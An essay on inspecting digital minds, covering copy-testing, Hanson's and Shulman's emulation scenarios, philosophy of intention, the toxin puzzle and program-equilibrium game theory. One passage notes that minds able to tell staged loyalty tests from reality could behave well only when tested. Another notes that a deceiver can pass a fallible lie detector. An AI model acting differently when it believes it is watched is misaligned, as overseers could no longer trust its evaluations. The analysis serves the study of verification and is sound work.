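# Inspectable minds and the social consequences of verifiable mental states

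## What it would mean to inspect a digital mind

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It might be an emulation, a program that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would, or an AI system, which engineers build and train without copying a particular person. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. AI systems are widely used, but people disagree about whether any of them are minds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say only that it is not obvious whether present systems are conscious to some degree.

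Inspecting a mind means examining its internal state, or testing copies of it, rather than watching its ordinary conduct. With humans, conduct is nearly all we have to go on. A lender looks at a borrower's record, and a jury looks at what the defendant did and wrote. Neither can examine the person's mental state directly, because no one can stop a living brain, read it out in full and start it again. A verifiable mental state is a belief, intention or value that an outside party could check with known error rates, without taking the owner's word for it.

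### What software allows

A running program's complete state is every number in its memory at a given instant. Whoever controls the machine can write that state to a file, which does not degrade as memories do, and most of what is unusual about digital minds follows from this. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility of preserving whole human minds and asking them, long afterwards, what they think of some new choice.

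An examiner can also pause the program and spend a month studying one instant of it, while the subject has no chance to compose itself. She can load the file into a second machine to get another mind with the same memories and habits, which diverges from the original only as their experiences differ. She can rerun the program from a saved state. A psychologist can't repeat a test on a person under identical conditions, because the person remembers the first one, but a restored copy remembers nothing of the earlier run. If the examiner gives it the same inputs, and the same random numbers where the program uses any, it does the same thing again. If she changes one detail of the scene and the behaviour changes, she knows that detail was responsible. She can compare Monday's file with Friday's to see what changed during the week.

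Whoever holds the file has all of these powers, and the holder may not be the mind itself. Most of Hanson's ems fear "mind theft" more than almost anything, because a thief with a copy could torture it, enslave it or search it for secrets.

Someone could also have a digital mind's complete file without understanding it. In an interview in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told Horgan that one can make an em, or brain emulation, by understanding only how each type of brain cell processes signals, without knowing why the whole works. An examiner might therefore have every number in the file and not know which of them represent a promise.

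### Three grades of inspection

Suppose a client wants an emulated contractor to rebuild her payroll system by the end of June. The contractor asks for half the fee in advance. She asks whether it intends to deliver, and it says yes.

The contractor's real plans are private information, which one party knows and the other cannot check. The client wants a credible commitment from the contractor, a promise that others have reason to believe will be kept. People usually secure such commitments indirectly, through references, penalty clauses and the threat of a lawsuit. Inspection is more direct, and how much the client learns depends on what she can inspect.

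If she can read only surface thoughts, she sees what the contractor is thinking as it answers. That is enough to catch a liar who says yes while thinking about how to stall her once the money arrives. It doesn't warn her about a contractor who sincerely but wrongly believes it will finish, or one who has taken on three other jobs and isn't thinking about them.

Reading a digital contractor's whole internal state would show a client its other jobs, its debts, the two clients it let down last year, and any lasting habits that make it give up when it gets tired. It would also reveal much that is none of her business, including every other client's secrets. But someone has to be able to interpret the state, and that ability may be missing for an emulation built cell by cell.

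Running copies through test situations avoids the problem of interpretation. The client copies the contractor just after it makes its promise and places the copy in a simulated mid-June, with the work half done and a rival offering double. She repeats the test with variations, such as a different temptation or a sick colleague, and counts the defaults. If 300 varied runs produce none, she can say with 95% confidence that the default rate is below about 1% in situations like the ones she staged, but she learns nothing about situations she did not think to stage. The tests also don't quite show whether the contractor intends to keep its promise, since a copy can sincerely intend to and still fail through bad luck or incompetence. A client with a business to run may well care more about the default rate than about intention.

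According to the blog Cold Takes, whether a simulated person feels pain when they burn a hand on a simulated stove is a question of philosophy, not of physics or biology. Its author believes that a detailed enough simulation of a human would be conscious. If so, the copies are conscious and have to live through all 300 staged crises.

All of these methods will make errors, including false positives, in which a test marks a truthful or innocent subject as deceptive or guilty. People regularly underestimate the importance of the base rate, the share of the tested population that really has the property tested for. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 contractors, 50 plan to vanish with the deposit, a base rate of 5%. A test that catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 10% of the honest contractors would flag 45 cheats and 95 honest people, so about two thirds of those flagged would have done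 nothing wrong. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of cheats the test catches and *f* the share of honest subjects it flags, the chance that a flagged subject is a cheat is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). With the same test, that chance is 32% for these contractors and 90% for a population that is half cheats. A client screening a mostly honest trade therefore needs a far more accurate test than a detective who knows that one of two suspects is guilty.

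### Hanson's readable colleagues

*The Age of Em* includes a section on mind reading among brain emulations, or ems. Hanson writes that putting matching areas of two emulated brains into matching activation states would let one em read the surface of the other's mind. This is presumably attractive because the reader's own brain does the interpreting, so nobody has to decode anything. The method would probably work best between very similar minds, and the most similar would be copies of a single original person, a group Hanson calls a clan. It is much harder to see how this would work for an AI system with no brain areas to match.

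In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson expects ems to let their team allies read the surface of their minds while software hides their feelings from outsiders. Team members typically start life as copies made together, then work, socialize and retire together, and reading each other's minds lets them trust one another even more. The software probably hides feelings from strangers better than any human can. Inspection within a team is mutual, unlike one-sided inspection, in which only one party can examine the other.

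Other devices in the book are more one-sided. Ems agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality while inside. Any odd situation might be a test of loyalty or an attempt to extract secrets, so ems behave especially well in odd situations. This is a clever deterrent, but a tester who wants to measure how a copy behaves when it thinks it is unobserved will learn only how it behaves when it suspects it is being watched. The simulations can still serve for both deterrence and measurement as long as real emergencies arouse the same suspicion as staged ones. If ems found a reliable way to tell the two apart, they could be loyal in the tests and do as they like the rest of the time.

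Hanson also describes a "safe", which lets one em convince another without revealing what it knows. Each em puts a short-lived copy of itself, called a spur, into a sealed compartment. Inside, the first em's spur can tell the other everything. The compartment then returns a yes or no, and the spurs end. The second em learns only whether its copy agreed after hearing what the first em knows. Hanson thinks rulers could use safes to reassure wary citizens. Police spurs could also search private files and report only the crimes they find, much as Bostrom and Shulman imagine an inspector that discards its memories after reporting. Courts could consult archived copies to settle what a defendant knew and intended at the time.

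A safe might be the best offer for the payroll client. Her spur could review the contractor's whole situation and report only one word, so the other clients' secrets would stay private.

### Shulman's tested copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argues that competition among emulations would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such groups need members whose loyalty is beyond doubt. Shulman describes a way to find them, which is to copy a saved state with particular motives and subject the copies to "exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations, and direct observation of their emulation software". If the copies pass, the saved state is trustworthy, and so is any fresh copy of it.

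But experience may change what the copies value. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a new one from the same file, so that the test result stays valid. This requires members who do not mind being deleted. Shulman thinks enough of them could be found, and cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact replica elsewhere.

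Once a mind's file has passed inspection, a billion copies of it can be run. Shulman pictures an army, bureaucracy and police force made up of such copies, perhaps with one watcher for each of the other residents. He also imagines joint teams of copies from both sides of a treaty inspecting compliance. He says the same system could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create permanent totalitarianism.

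Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He doubts that a mind's values sit in a small, separable part that an inspector could read, and he expects that finding and removing differences in values would "in general be quite expensive". He also thinks selecting for extreme loyalty would weaken other abilities, perhaps mental agility. He objects that short-lived copies learn too little. Workers who adapt to different jobs grow apart, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned back into a single mind. He adds that most of the gains Shulman wants are available through property, contract and trade, which work well enough among people who cannot read one another's minds.

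I think the objection about learning is the strongest of these. If we restore the payroll contractor every morning to the state that passed the test, it will be reliable, but it will have to learn the payroll system from scratch every day. Shulman allows for new snapshots after a copy has learned what it needs for a task, but each new snapshot is a slightly different mind, and somebody has to decide whether to test it again.

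### Scenarios and their assumptions

Hanson and Shulman both describe hypothetical scenarios. Hanson assumes cheap emulations that others can copy and run at different speeds, in competitive markets with little regulation, and then applies standard findings from physics, economics and the other social sciences. He calls the results "educated and often weak guesses". Shulman calls his paper "a very brief sketch".

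Critics have questioned these assumptions. A computer scientist writing on the blog Computational Complexity put the odds of ems much lower than Hanson does, and pointed out that if consciousness requires quantum entanglement, nobody could copy a mind without destroying the original. That would rule out both saved states and copy testing. The same writer thought it more likely that we would get em-like machines with no true consciousness. This possibility matters less for the client's forecast, which needs only a copy that behaves as the contractor would, and Shulman expressly sets aside the question of whether emulations have mental states. It matters more to anyone who wants to read an intention from the file. Bryan Caplan, on the economics site Econlib (2016), granted the technology but found the reasoning less than rigorous, and his first complaint was that Hanson "only pretends to dodge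 philosophy of mind". Baum's *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017) was more favorable toward the method of applying present social science to a future scenario.

Hanson assumed that when emulations arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities. That now looks wrong, because AI has advanced a great deal since then and emulation has not. The first digital minds that anyone seriously inspects will therefore probably not share the brain's structure. Copy testing suits such minds as well as it suits emulations, but surface reading between like minds does not suit them, and whole-state reading has to start from research on current AI models.

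### Where evidence can come from

Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* observes that all our evidence about how human societies behave comes from the past. No past society could read minds, so we have only indirect evidence about how inspectable minds would affect society.

Philosophers can ask whether "it means to deliver" refers to anything in a mind that an inspector could find, but they cannot establish by argument how often an inspector would be right. Economists and game theorists can prove what follows when traders have no secrets or players can read each other's programs, though their proofs concern idealized players who do not tire or take offence. Cryptographers can build protocols that convince a stranger of a fact about a program and reveal nothing more. The mathematics does not settle whether that fact is about the intention the stranger cares about or only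 about a line of code.

Laboratory work on brains and AI models has measured error rates. But the human subjects are mostly volunteers with little at stake, and it is not clear that an AI model is the kind of mind that makes promises. Experiments on white lies and tact, and field studies of organizations that have tried radical openness, involve people in real relationships, but all of those people could still keep their thoughts private.

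The closest historical parallel to institutions that inspect minds is probably the lie detector. Its history shows how employers and governments use a test that they half believe. But because the test is poor, we can only guess how much of the damage came from its errors and how much a good test would also have caused. Court doctrine on intent is much older, but judges developed it precisely because nobody could look inside a defendant's head. The statutes that now protect brain data are new, and they reflect what legislators feared before they had much experience of mind inspection.

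## Philosophical arguments on whether intentions can be verified

An inspector can check whether the payroll contractor intends to deliver only if some fact about the contractor makes "it intends to deliver" true or false. Philosophers disagree about what that fact is, and some think that in many cases no such fact exists.

### What an inspector would look for

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009), the philosopher Michael Bratman says that people settle on partial plans in advance and fill them in as time goes by. His *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) argues that intentions are typically elements in such plans, and that no cluster of desires and beliefs amounts to an intention. For example, someone can sensibly want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing there is no time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Intentions also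 resist reconsideration and prompt further reasoning about how to carry them out, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009).

A contractor that intends to deliver in June should turn down other work that would fill its June, order the software it will need, and not reconsider when a slightly better offer turns up. Thinking that delivering would be best isn't enough for intending to do it, since a smoker can judge that he ought to quit and still intend to go on smoking. This example counts against Donald Davidson's later view, which identifies intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable.

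Effort toward a goal does not prove an intention to achieve it either. Bratman describes someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target that is hard to hit, and the player knows he cannot hit both because the machines would shut down first. It is reasonable for him to try for both and take whichever he gets. If he hits one, he does so intentionally. But Bratman argues that he did not *intend* to hit it, since he would then have had to intend to hit the other too, and he knew he couldn't hit both. A contractor might similarly work on projects for two clients while knowing that it can finish only one. An inspector who looked only at the effort going into one project could easily mistake it for a commitment to finish that project.

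In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In that sense, a positive answer "gives a reason for acting" (quoted in Frey 2023). The question does not apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that." It also distinguishes "I am going to deliver in June" as an expression of intention from the same words as a forecast. Anscombe also argued that when we call an action intentional, we do not mention any extra feature that it has at the time. If she is right, an inspector who searches the contractor's file for an item that is the intention may be looking for the wrong sort of thing, and might do better to ask the contractor why it is doing what it does.

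*Intention* (Thompson, 1998) gives the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. If list and basket don't match, the shopper changes the basket and the detective changes his list. Suppose an inspector finds a representation of a finished payroll system on 30 June in the contractor's file. It could be a goal, like the shopper's list, or a forecast, like the detective's. She can find out by staging a delay for a copy of the contractor. If the copy works late to catch up, the representation was probably a goal, and if it only revises the date, it was a forecast.

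The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some of Anscombe's followers deny that intending is a mental state. On their view, to intend something is to be already on the way to doing it, however little one has done. If they are right, a saved file of a mind might not settle what it intends, just as a photograph of a woman with one foot off the kerb does not settle whether she is crossing the road. The more common view among philosophers of action is that intention is a mental state, and inspectors who try to verify intentions rely on that view.

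### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a brain scanner that reads intentions perfectly. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if the scanner shows, at midnight tonight, that you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. The money will reach your account hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

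Getting the money is harder than it looks, because if you are planning at midnight to take the million and leave the vial alone, you do not intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. Perhaps you should really drink it, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by ten in the morning the money will either be in your account or not, and nothing you do in the afternoon can change that. You will then have no reason to drink, and the illness will be a good reason not to.

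You might decide to intend tonight to drink the toxin, then change your mind tomorrow. This also fails, because if you plan to change your mind, you do not intend to drink; at most you intend to intend. Hiring a hitman to kill you unless you drink would give you a reason to drink, but the contract rules out such incentives, along with hypnosis and arranging to forget the facts. Close to midnight, you are repeating "I will drink that toxin" through gritted teeth.

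A perfect scanner examining someone in Kavka's toxin puzzle would find a strong wish to have the intention and a sentence repeating in their head, but no intention to drink. Kavka concluded that intentions are better viewed as dispositions to act, based on reasons to act, than as inner performances or commands to oneself. Our reasons for action constrain what we can intend, much as our evidence constrains what we can believe.

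For the payroll client, this means that inspection might find a commitment but can't create one. Suppose she offers any contractor the whole fee in advance if the inspector finds that it intends to deliver. A contractor that doesn't care about her, its word or its reputation is in much the same position as Kavka's subject. It knows beforehand that once it has the money, it will have no reason to do the work. If she holds back half the fee until the system works, the same contractor can easily intend to deliver.

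Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, disagreed with Kavka and argued that it is rational to drink the toxin. He adapts a story of Hume's about two farmers. My crops ripen next week and yours a week later, and we both do better if we harvest together. But I am about to retire to Florida, so once you have helped me I gain nothing by helping you. If you can tell whether I am sincere, you will help me only if I intend to help you in return. Gauthier argues that I should therefore judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the assurances it lets me give. A person who deliberates in the best way will give an assurance and keep it, provided that keeping it leaves him better off than if he had never given it. Such a person drinks the toxin, because a million dollars with a day's illness is better than no money and no illness. Some people find this mad, but Gauthier replies that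 it is mad not to be the sort of person who would drink.

*On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (Levy, 2009) argues that a good reason to form an intention is not necessarily a reason to carry it out. The million dollars made the intention worth having, but drinking the toxin earns nothing more and hurts. Levy thinks Gauthier has not ruled out that it could be rational to form an intention that would be irrational to carry out. This seems right if we consider only the choice in the afternoon. But people who reason as Gauthier does get the million and people who reason as Kavka does don't, so a mind that expected frequent inspection would have reason to become the first kind if it could. A perfect mind reader would therefore get different results from one person of each kind, even if both received the same offer and wanted the money equally.

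Bratman's solution adds a test of regret. In the version given in MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) lecture notes, a resolution passes if, at the end of the plan, you would be glad to have stuck to it and would regret not having done so. A resolution to stop after two glasses of wine will probably pass. The toxin drinker's resolution fails because drinking makes him ill by evening and earns him nothing. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, calls this kind of appeal to later regret "particularly compelling".

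Other writers have tried to explain what stops you from forming the intention. In *Intentions, action, and reasons*, Semerani (2025) reviews one answer, which is that the million is a reason for being in a certain state and so not a real reason for intending. In *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, Rudy-Hiller (2019) objects that people do sometimes form intentions for the sake of having them, as when someone settles a question now to stop thinking about it and get on with important work.

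In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (2021) holds that the toxin puzzle raises difficult questions about intending itself, not only about rational intending. In Mele's case, as Rudy-Hiller recounts it, Ted is under a curse that makes him drink any vial of toxin he meets. Ted can choose only whether to drink it intentionally. Since he will be ill either way, he may as well intend to drink, and he collects the million. Ted has no good reason to drink, so the lack of one can't be what stops everybody else from intending to. Mele concludes that other people can't form the intention because they believe they won't even try to drink when the time comes. Rudy-Hiller thinks this belief depends on a more basic one, that they will have no motive that could explain their drinking.

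Digital minds could have much better evidence about what they will try to do. The billionaire could run 100 copies of an emulation forward to the afternoon and show the original that none of them drank. If the original believed him, then on Mele's account it could no longer intend to drink. Running copies would also measure a disposition to drink, whereas the scanner measures an intention. A person who sincerely intends at midnight to drink but changes his mind over lunch would pass the scanner, though his copies would leave the vial untouched. If the billionaire relied on copies, he would in effect be paying for the disposition rather than the intention he offered to pay for.

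### Whether there is always something to find

Kavka stipulates that the scanner can always detect whether the intention is present. Several philosophers have given reasons to doubt that there is always a definite answer. They wrote mostly about meaning and belief, but their reasons also apply to intentions, because an inspector who reports an intention has to say what it is an intention *to do*. The inspector's best reply is that she can rerun a digital mind many times and report how often the copies follow through, and under what conditions, instead of giving a yes or no.

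W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist working out an unknown language from scratch. The speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and the linguist can adjust the rest of her translation manual so that either meaning fits everything the speakers are disposed to say. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which manual is right. Rerunning a mind does not refute this, because reruns reveal only dispositions, and Quine already assumed that the linguist knew all of those. But readings that fit every possible rerun also predict the same conduct, so if "deliver" has two such readings in a contractor's mind, the client gets her payroll system under either one.

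Davidson thought that an interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together, assuming that the person is mostly reasonable. If the contractor promises delivery by the end of June and delivers on 10 July, it may have understood the date as firm and lost interest, or it may have taken the date as approximate. Reruns help a good deal in telling these apart, because the inspector can tell a copy, just after the promise, that the client can't use the system if it arrives after 30 June, and see whether the copy finishes on time. Davidson compared the choice that remains after all the evidence is in to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which is harmless as long as everyone knows which scale is in use. An inspector would therefore have to state what she assumed about the contractor's beliefs and desires.

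Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) argues that beliefs are real in the way that a pattern in noisy data is real, because a description much shorter than the full data can predict most of it. But two people can see different patterns in the same data and accept different errors, and Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which of them had found a person's real beliefs. Suppose two inspectors rerun a contractor's mind 100 times. One might conclude that it means to keep its word, and the other that it means to avoid a confrontation. Both descriptions could fit 93 of the runs and fail on different ones. More reruns would usually show which description is better, because an inspector can stage the situations in which their predictions differ. If both keep predicting equally well, the client can use either to forecast what the contractor will do, but nobody should punish the contractor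 on the basis of only one.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) discusses cases in which it is not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. For example, a man who is gradually forgetting his college years might pick a former neighbour's surname from a list but be unable to recall it when asked, and it is unclear whether he still believes that this was the neighbour's name. Schwitzgebel prefers to describe what such a person is disposed to do and experience in various circumstances.

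Intentions can presumably fade in the same way. A contractor might work hard just after the client calls and look for excuses after a week of silence. The reply from reruns works best here, because a record of when the copies deliver and when they don't describes this contractor better than a yes or a no could. But the client asked a yes-or-no question, and courts sort intent into categories such as purpose and knowledge, so in practice somebody would have to decide which records count as a yes.

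### Ninety-three deliveries in a hundred

Suppose the inspector copies the contractor just after it makes its promise and runs the copy through June 100 times, and the copy delivers in 93 of them. If the runs are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the delivery rate in such scenes is about 86% to 97%. The runs can't have been exact repeats, and what differed between them matters a great deal.

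Perhaps the inspector staged 93 ordinary Junes and 7 in which a rival offered double the fee, and the contractor defaulted in exactly those 7. It then has a definite intention, which is to deliver unless someone doubles the fee. The 93 deliveries reflect only how many ordinary Junes the inspector chose to stage, and with 50 rival offers she would have counted 50. Or perhaps the contractor tried equally hard in every run but met a bug it couldn't fix in 7 of them, in which case it intended to deliver in all 100. It might also have formed no intention about the payroll system and simply be working through its inbox, where the job happens to be near the top.

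The count verifies a tendency to deliver in the scenes tested. This is only part of an intention as Kavka understood it, because he took the disposition to rest on reasons. To find the reasons, the inspector could ask the copies Anscombe's question, why they are doing the work. The copies may be mistaken or lying, but she can check their answers. If they say they want the second half of the fee, she can stage a June in which the client has already paid it and cannot get it back. Copies that still deliver had some other reason as well. On its own, 93 out of 100 supports only a prediction of delivery, but it is strong evidence of an intention to deliver if the reasons hold up and the seven failures turn out to be accidents.

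The choice of scenes also brings in assumptions about the world. Someone has to decide how often rivals really offer double, and reading the contractor's file won't settle that. The inspector also has to decide what counts as delivering. Anscombe pointed out that one action can have many descriptions, and that the agent may know it under some and not others. If a system pays everyone correctly but arrives on 2 July, the client might consider it a failure and the contractor a success, because the contractor had always meant to deliver "around the end of June".

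The test may also disturb what it measures. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman (2017) asks why it is rational to follow through on an intention that you would abandon if you deliberated again. Much of the value of intentions comes from not having to deliberate again. But a scene in which a rival asks "Are you sure this job is still worth your while?" prompts the copy to do so. If most of the inspector's scenes are like this, she will learn what the contractor would decide after deliberating again, and may mark a steady contractor as unreliable.

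### When the contractor does not deliver

Suppose the inspector reports that the contractor intends to deliver, but the payroll system isn't ready by July. Leaving aside bad luck, the contractor may have had no definite intention, the inspector may have misread a definite one, or the contractor may have changed its mind after she read it correctly. These cases look the same to the client but call for different remedies.

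A misreading comes from a fault in the instrument or in how the inspector used it. Wapner (2024) reworks the toxin puzzle, replacing Kavka's perfect scanner with a fallible lie detector. He gives current estimates of 70% to 80% both for recognizing truthful statements and for catching false ones, and warns that the real figures are difficult to determine. If a detector catches 75% of false statements, someone who falsely claims that he intends to drink the toxin passes one time in four, so he wins an average of $250,000 from the $1 million prize without drinking it. With a digital mind, the inspector can at least go back to the saved file and read the mind's state at midnight again with a better instrument.

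A better instrument won't help if the contractor had no definite intention. Signs of this would be that good instruments keep giving conflicting results, or that the answer changes with the wording of the question, however many runs the inspector adds. She should then report that the contractor is undecided and describe what its conduct depends on. If her contract allows only a yes or a no, either answer will look like a misreading later, and the client may accuse the contractor of lying when it had no definite intention to lie about.

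If the contractor changed its mind, the original reading was correct. Gauthier accepts that a person who gave a sincere assurance can later have reason to change his mind, because he misjudged the situation, because it became significantly different from what he had reasonably anticipated, or because his values and priorities changed. For example, the contractor might learn in mid-June that the client plans to use the new system to underpay her staff, and few people would want it to carry on regardless. By comparing the file from the day of the promise with a later one, the inspector might be able to show that the contractor was sincere at the time. This would clear it of lying, but the client would still not have a payroll system. Unless the inspector had thought to stage that discovery, the client would have needed to protect herself by inspecting again during June or holding back half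 the fee.

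## Game theory of minds that can read each other

So far only the client has inspected anyone. If the contractor can also inspect her, each can base their actions on what they find in the other. Game theorists have worked out the possible outcomes in some detail.

Their standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the client must send the fee and the contractor must send the finished system at the same moment, they will never deal again, and no court will enforce the deal. If the system arrives, the client gets 5 by keeping her money and 3 by paying. If it doesn't arrive, she gets 1 by keeping her money and 0 by paying. So she does better by defecting whatever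 the contractor does. The contractor is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, though both would prefer 3.

### Programs that read each other

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a modified game in which players submit programs to act for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

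One such pair consists of two copies of a very short program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. When both players submit it, each gets 3. If the client switches to any other program, the contractor's program defects. She then gets 1 if her new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so switching always lowers her payoff. Economists had the idea well before Tennenholtz. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

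The copy program avoids the difficulty in Kavka's toxin puzzle, where the reason to drink the toxin disappears once the money has arrived. A submitted program runs as written and cannot reconsider. But this works only if the code each player reads is the code that will run. An emulated contractor that goes on thinking after the inspection could still change its mind.

The copy program is also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if someone from a different community writes a slightly different version, the two versions will defect on each other. Even an extra blank line would cause this. Digital minds would constantly have this problem, since two copies of an emulation stop matching as soon as one has a conversation that the other doesn't.

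### Proving that the other will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with mathematical proof. The paper's program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. So no opponent can exploit it, provided its logic proves only true statements.

The program cooperates with its own copy, though the reason is harder to see. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves this. It says that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, it can also prove S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". Each program's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so anyone who reads the code can prove that if S is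 provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

A real program cannot search for ever, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that only search for proofs up to a certain length. With a large enough limit, the copies still cooperate. They also study a more lenient program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two such programs defect on each other by the same theorem, because "both programs defect" is now the sentence that has a proof. They left open what happens when the strict program meets the lenient one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, showed that, in one precisely defined proof system, the strict program defects and the lenient one cooperates,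 so the lenient one gets 0. Common sense could therefore easily mislead someone designing a trusting mind.

Proving things about another mind is also hard for the mind inspecting it. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. The same is probably true of a brain emulation built cell by cell.

### Running the other and copying it

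*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

When two of these programs meet, the client's program may simulate the contractor's, which may simulate the client's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain eventually ends. Each earlier program then copies the cooperation of the program it simulated, so both players always cooperate.

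If the contractor submits a program that always defects, the client's program still cooperates with probability ε, and the contractor gets 5. Otherwise, the client's program detects the defection in its simulation and defects too, and the contractor gets 1. The contractor's average payoff is 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. When ε is 5%, that is 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. Always defecting would be more profitable than cooperating only if ε were above one half. A program that defects at random, say one time in five, is harder to deter, because the simulation often shows it cooperating just before it defects. With these payoffs, ε must be no more than one third to make every such program less profitable than cooperating.

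A smaller ε deters defectors better but makes the chains longer. A chain averages 1/ε programs, which is 20 when ε is 5% and 4 when it is 25%. If the programs are conscious minds, each side would start and end about 20 of them to settle one deal when ε is 5%.

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that the simulating program and the proof-based program also cooperate with each other, although they reach their decisions in different ways. The copy program cooperates with neither. Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts up to two more, and with a small ε the number may grow without end. If a program instead simulates only one of the others, chosen at random, the simulation may show a defection without showing whether it was unprovoked or a punishment of the third player. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs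 the same sequence of random numbers, so that they agree on how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot reach every equilibrium that comparing texts can.

### Knowing only part of the other program

A client will rarely know the contractor's exact program. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities over the programs it might be facing. For example, its opponent might be 70% likely to be the proof-based program and 30% likely to be one that always defects. Each program also has a level of caution. At a caution of 0.8, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is a program it would cooperate with if it were certain which program it was facing.

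The study tested eight programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, the strict and lenient proof-based programs, and four that simulate their opponent in various ways. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. Transparency was the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The study blurred this information in two ways, making it hard to tell apart either programs that behave alike or programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

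| Caution | Programs that behave alike are confused | Programs with similar code are confused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations that began with random mixtures of the eight programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population at or above the threshold ended in full cooperation, and none below it did. With a caution of 0.8 and confusion by behaviour, for example, mutual defection was the only equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, and every population cooperated fully at 0.48. Programs that required certainty cooperated only once they knew exactly which program they faced.

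These thresholds come from eight toy programs and one set of payoffs, so there is no reason to expect real minds to start cooperating at 0.48. They also depend on a convention about how long certain proofs have to be, which is an unsolved problem in logic. With the opposite convention, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but some cooperative equilibria also appear at low transparency and vanish as it rises.

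A theorem in the same paper seems more useful for judging inspection in general. Suppose each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. Then, however much else the players can see, the only pure equilibria are those of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, if inspection can't distinguish a contractor that will deliver from one that will walk away in mid-June, a detailed reading of the contractor's other mental states won't help the client.

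### Translucent people

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) discusses a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but once free he will have no reason to keep the promise. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something the kidnapper could blackmail him with. This would bind him to his promise, which looks like a handicap but could save his life. A victim whose mind the kidnapper could read might not need to confess anything, as long as he was the sort of person who keeps such promises.

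In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier considered "translucent" people, whose dispositions others can't see clearly but can guess better than chance. He compared people who defect whenever it benefits them with conditional cooperators, who cooperate with those they take to be cooperators.

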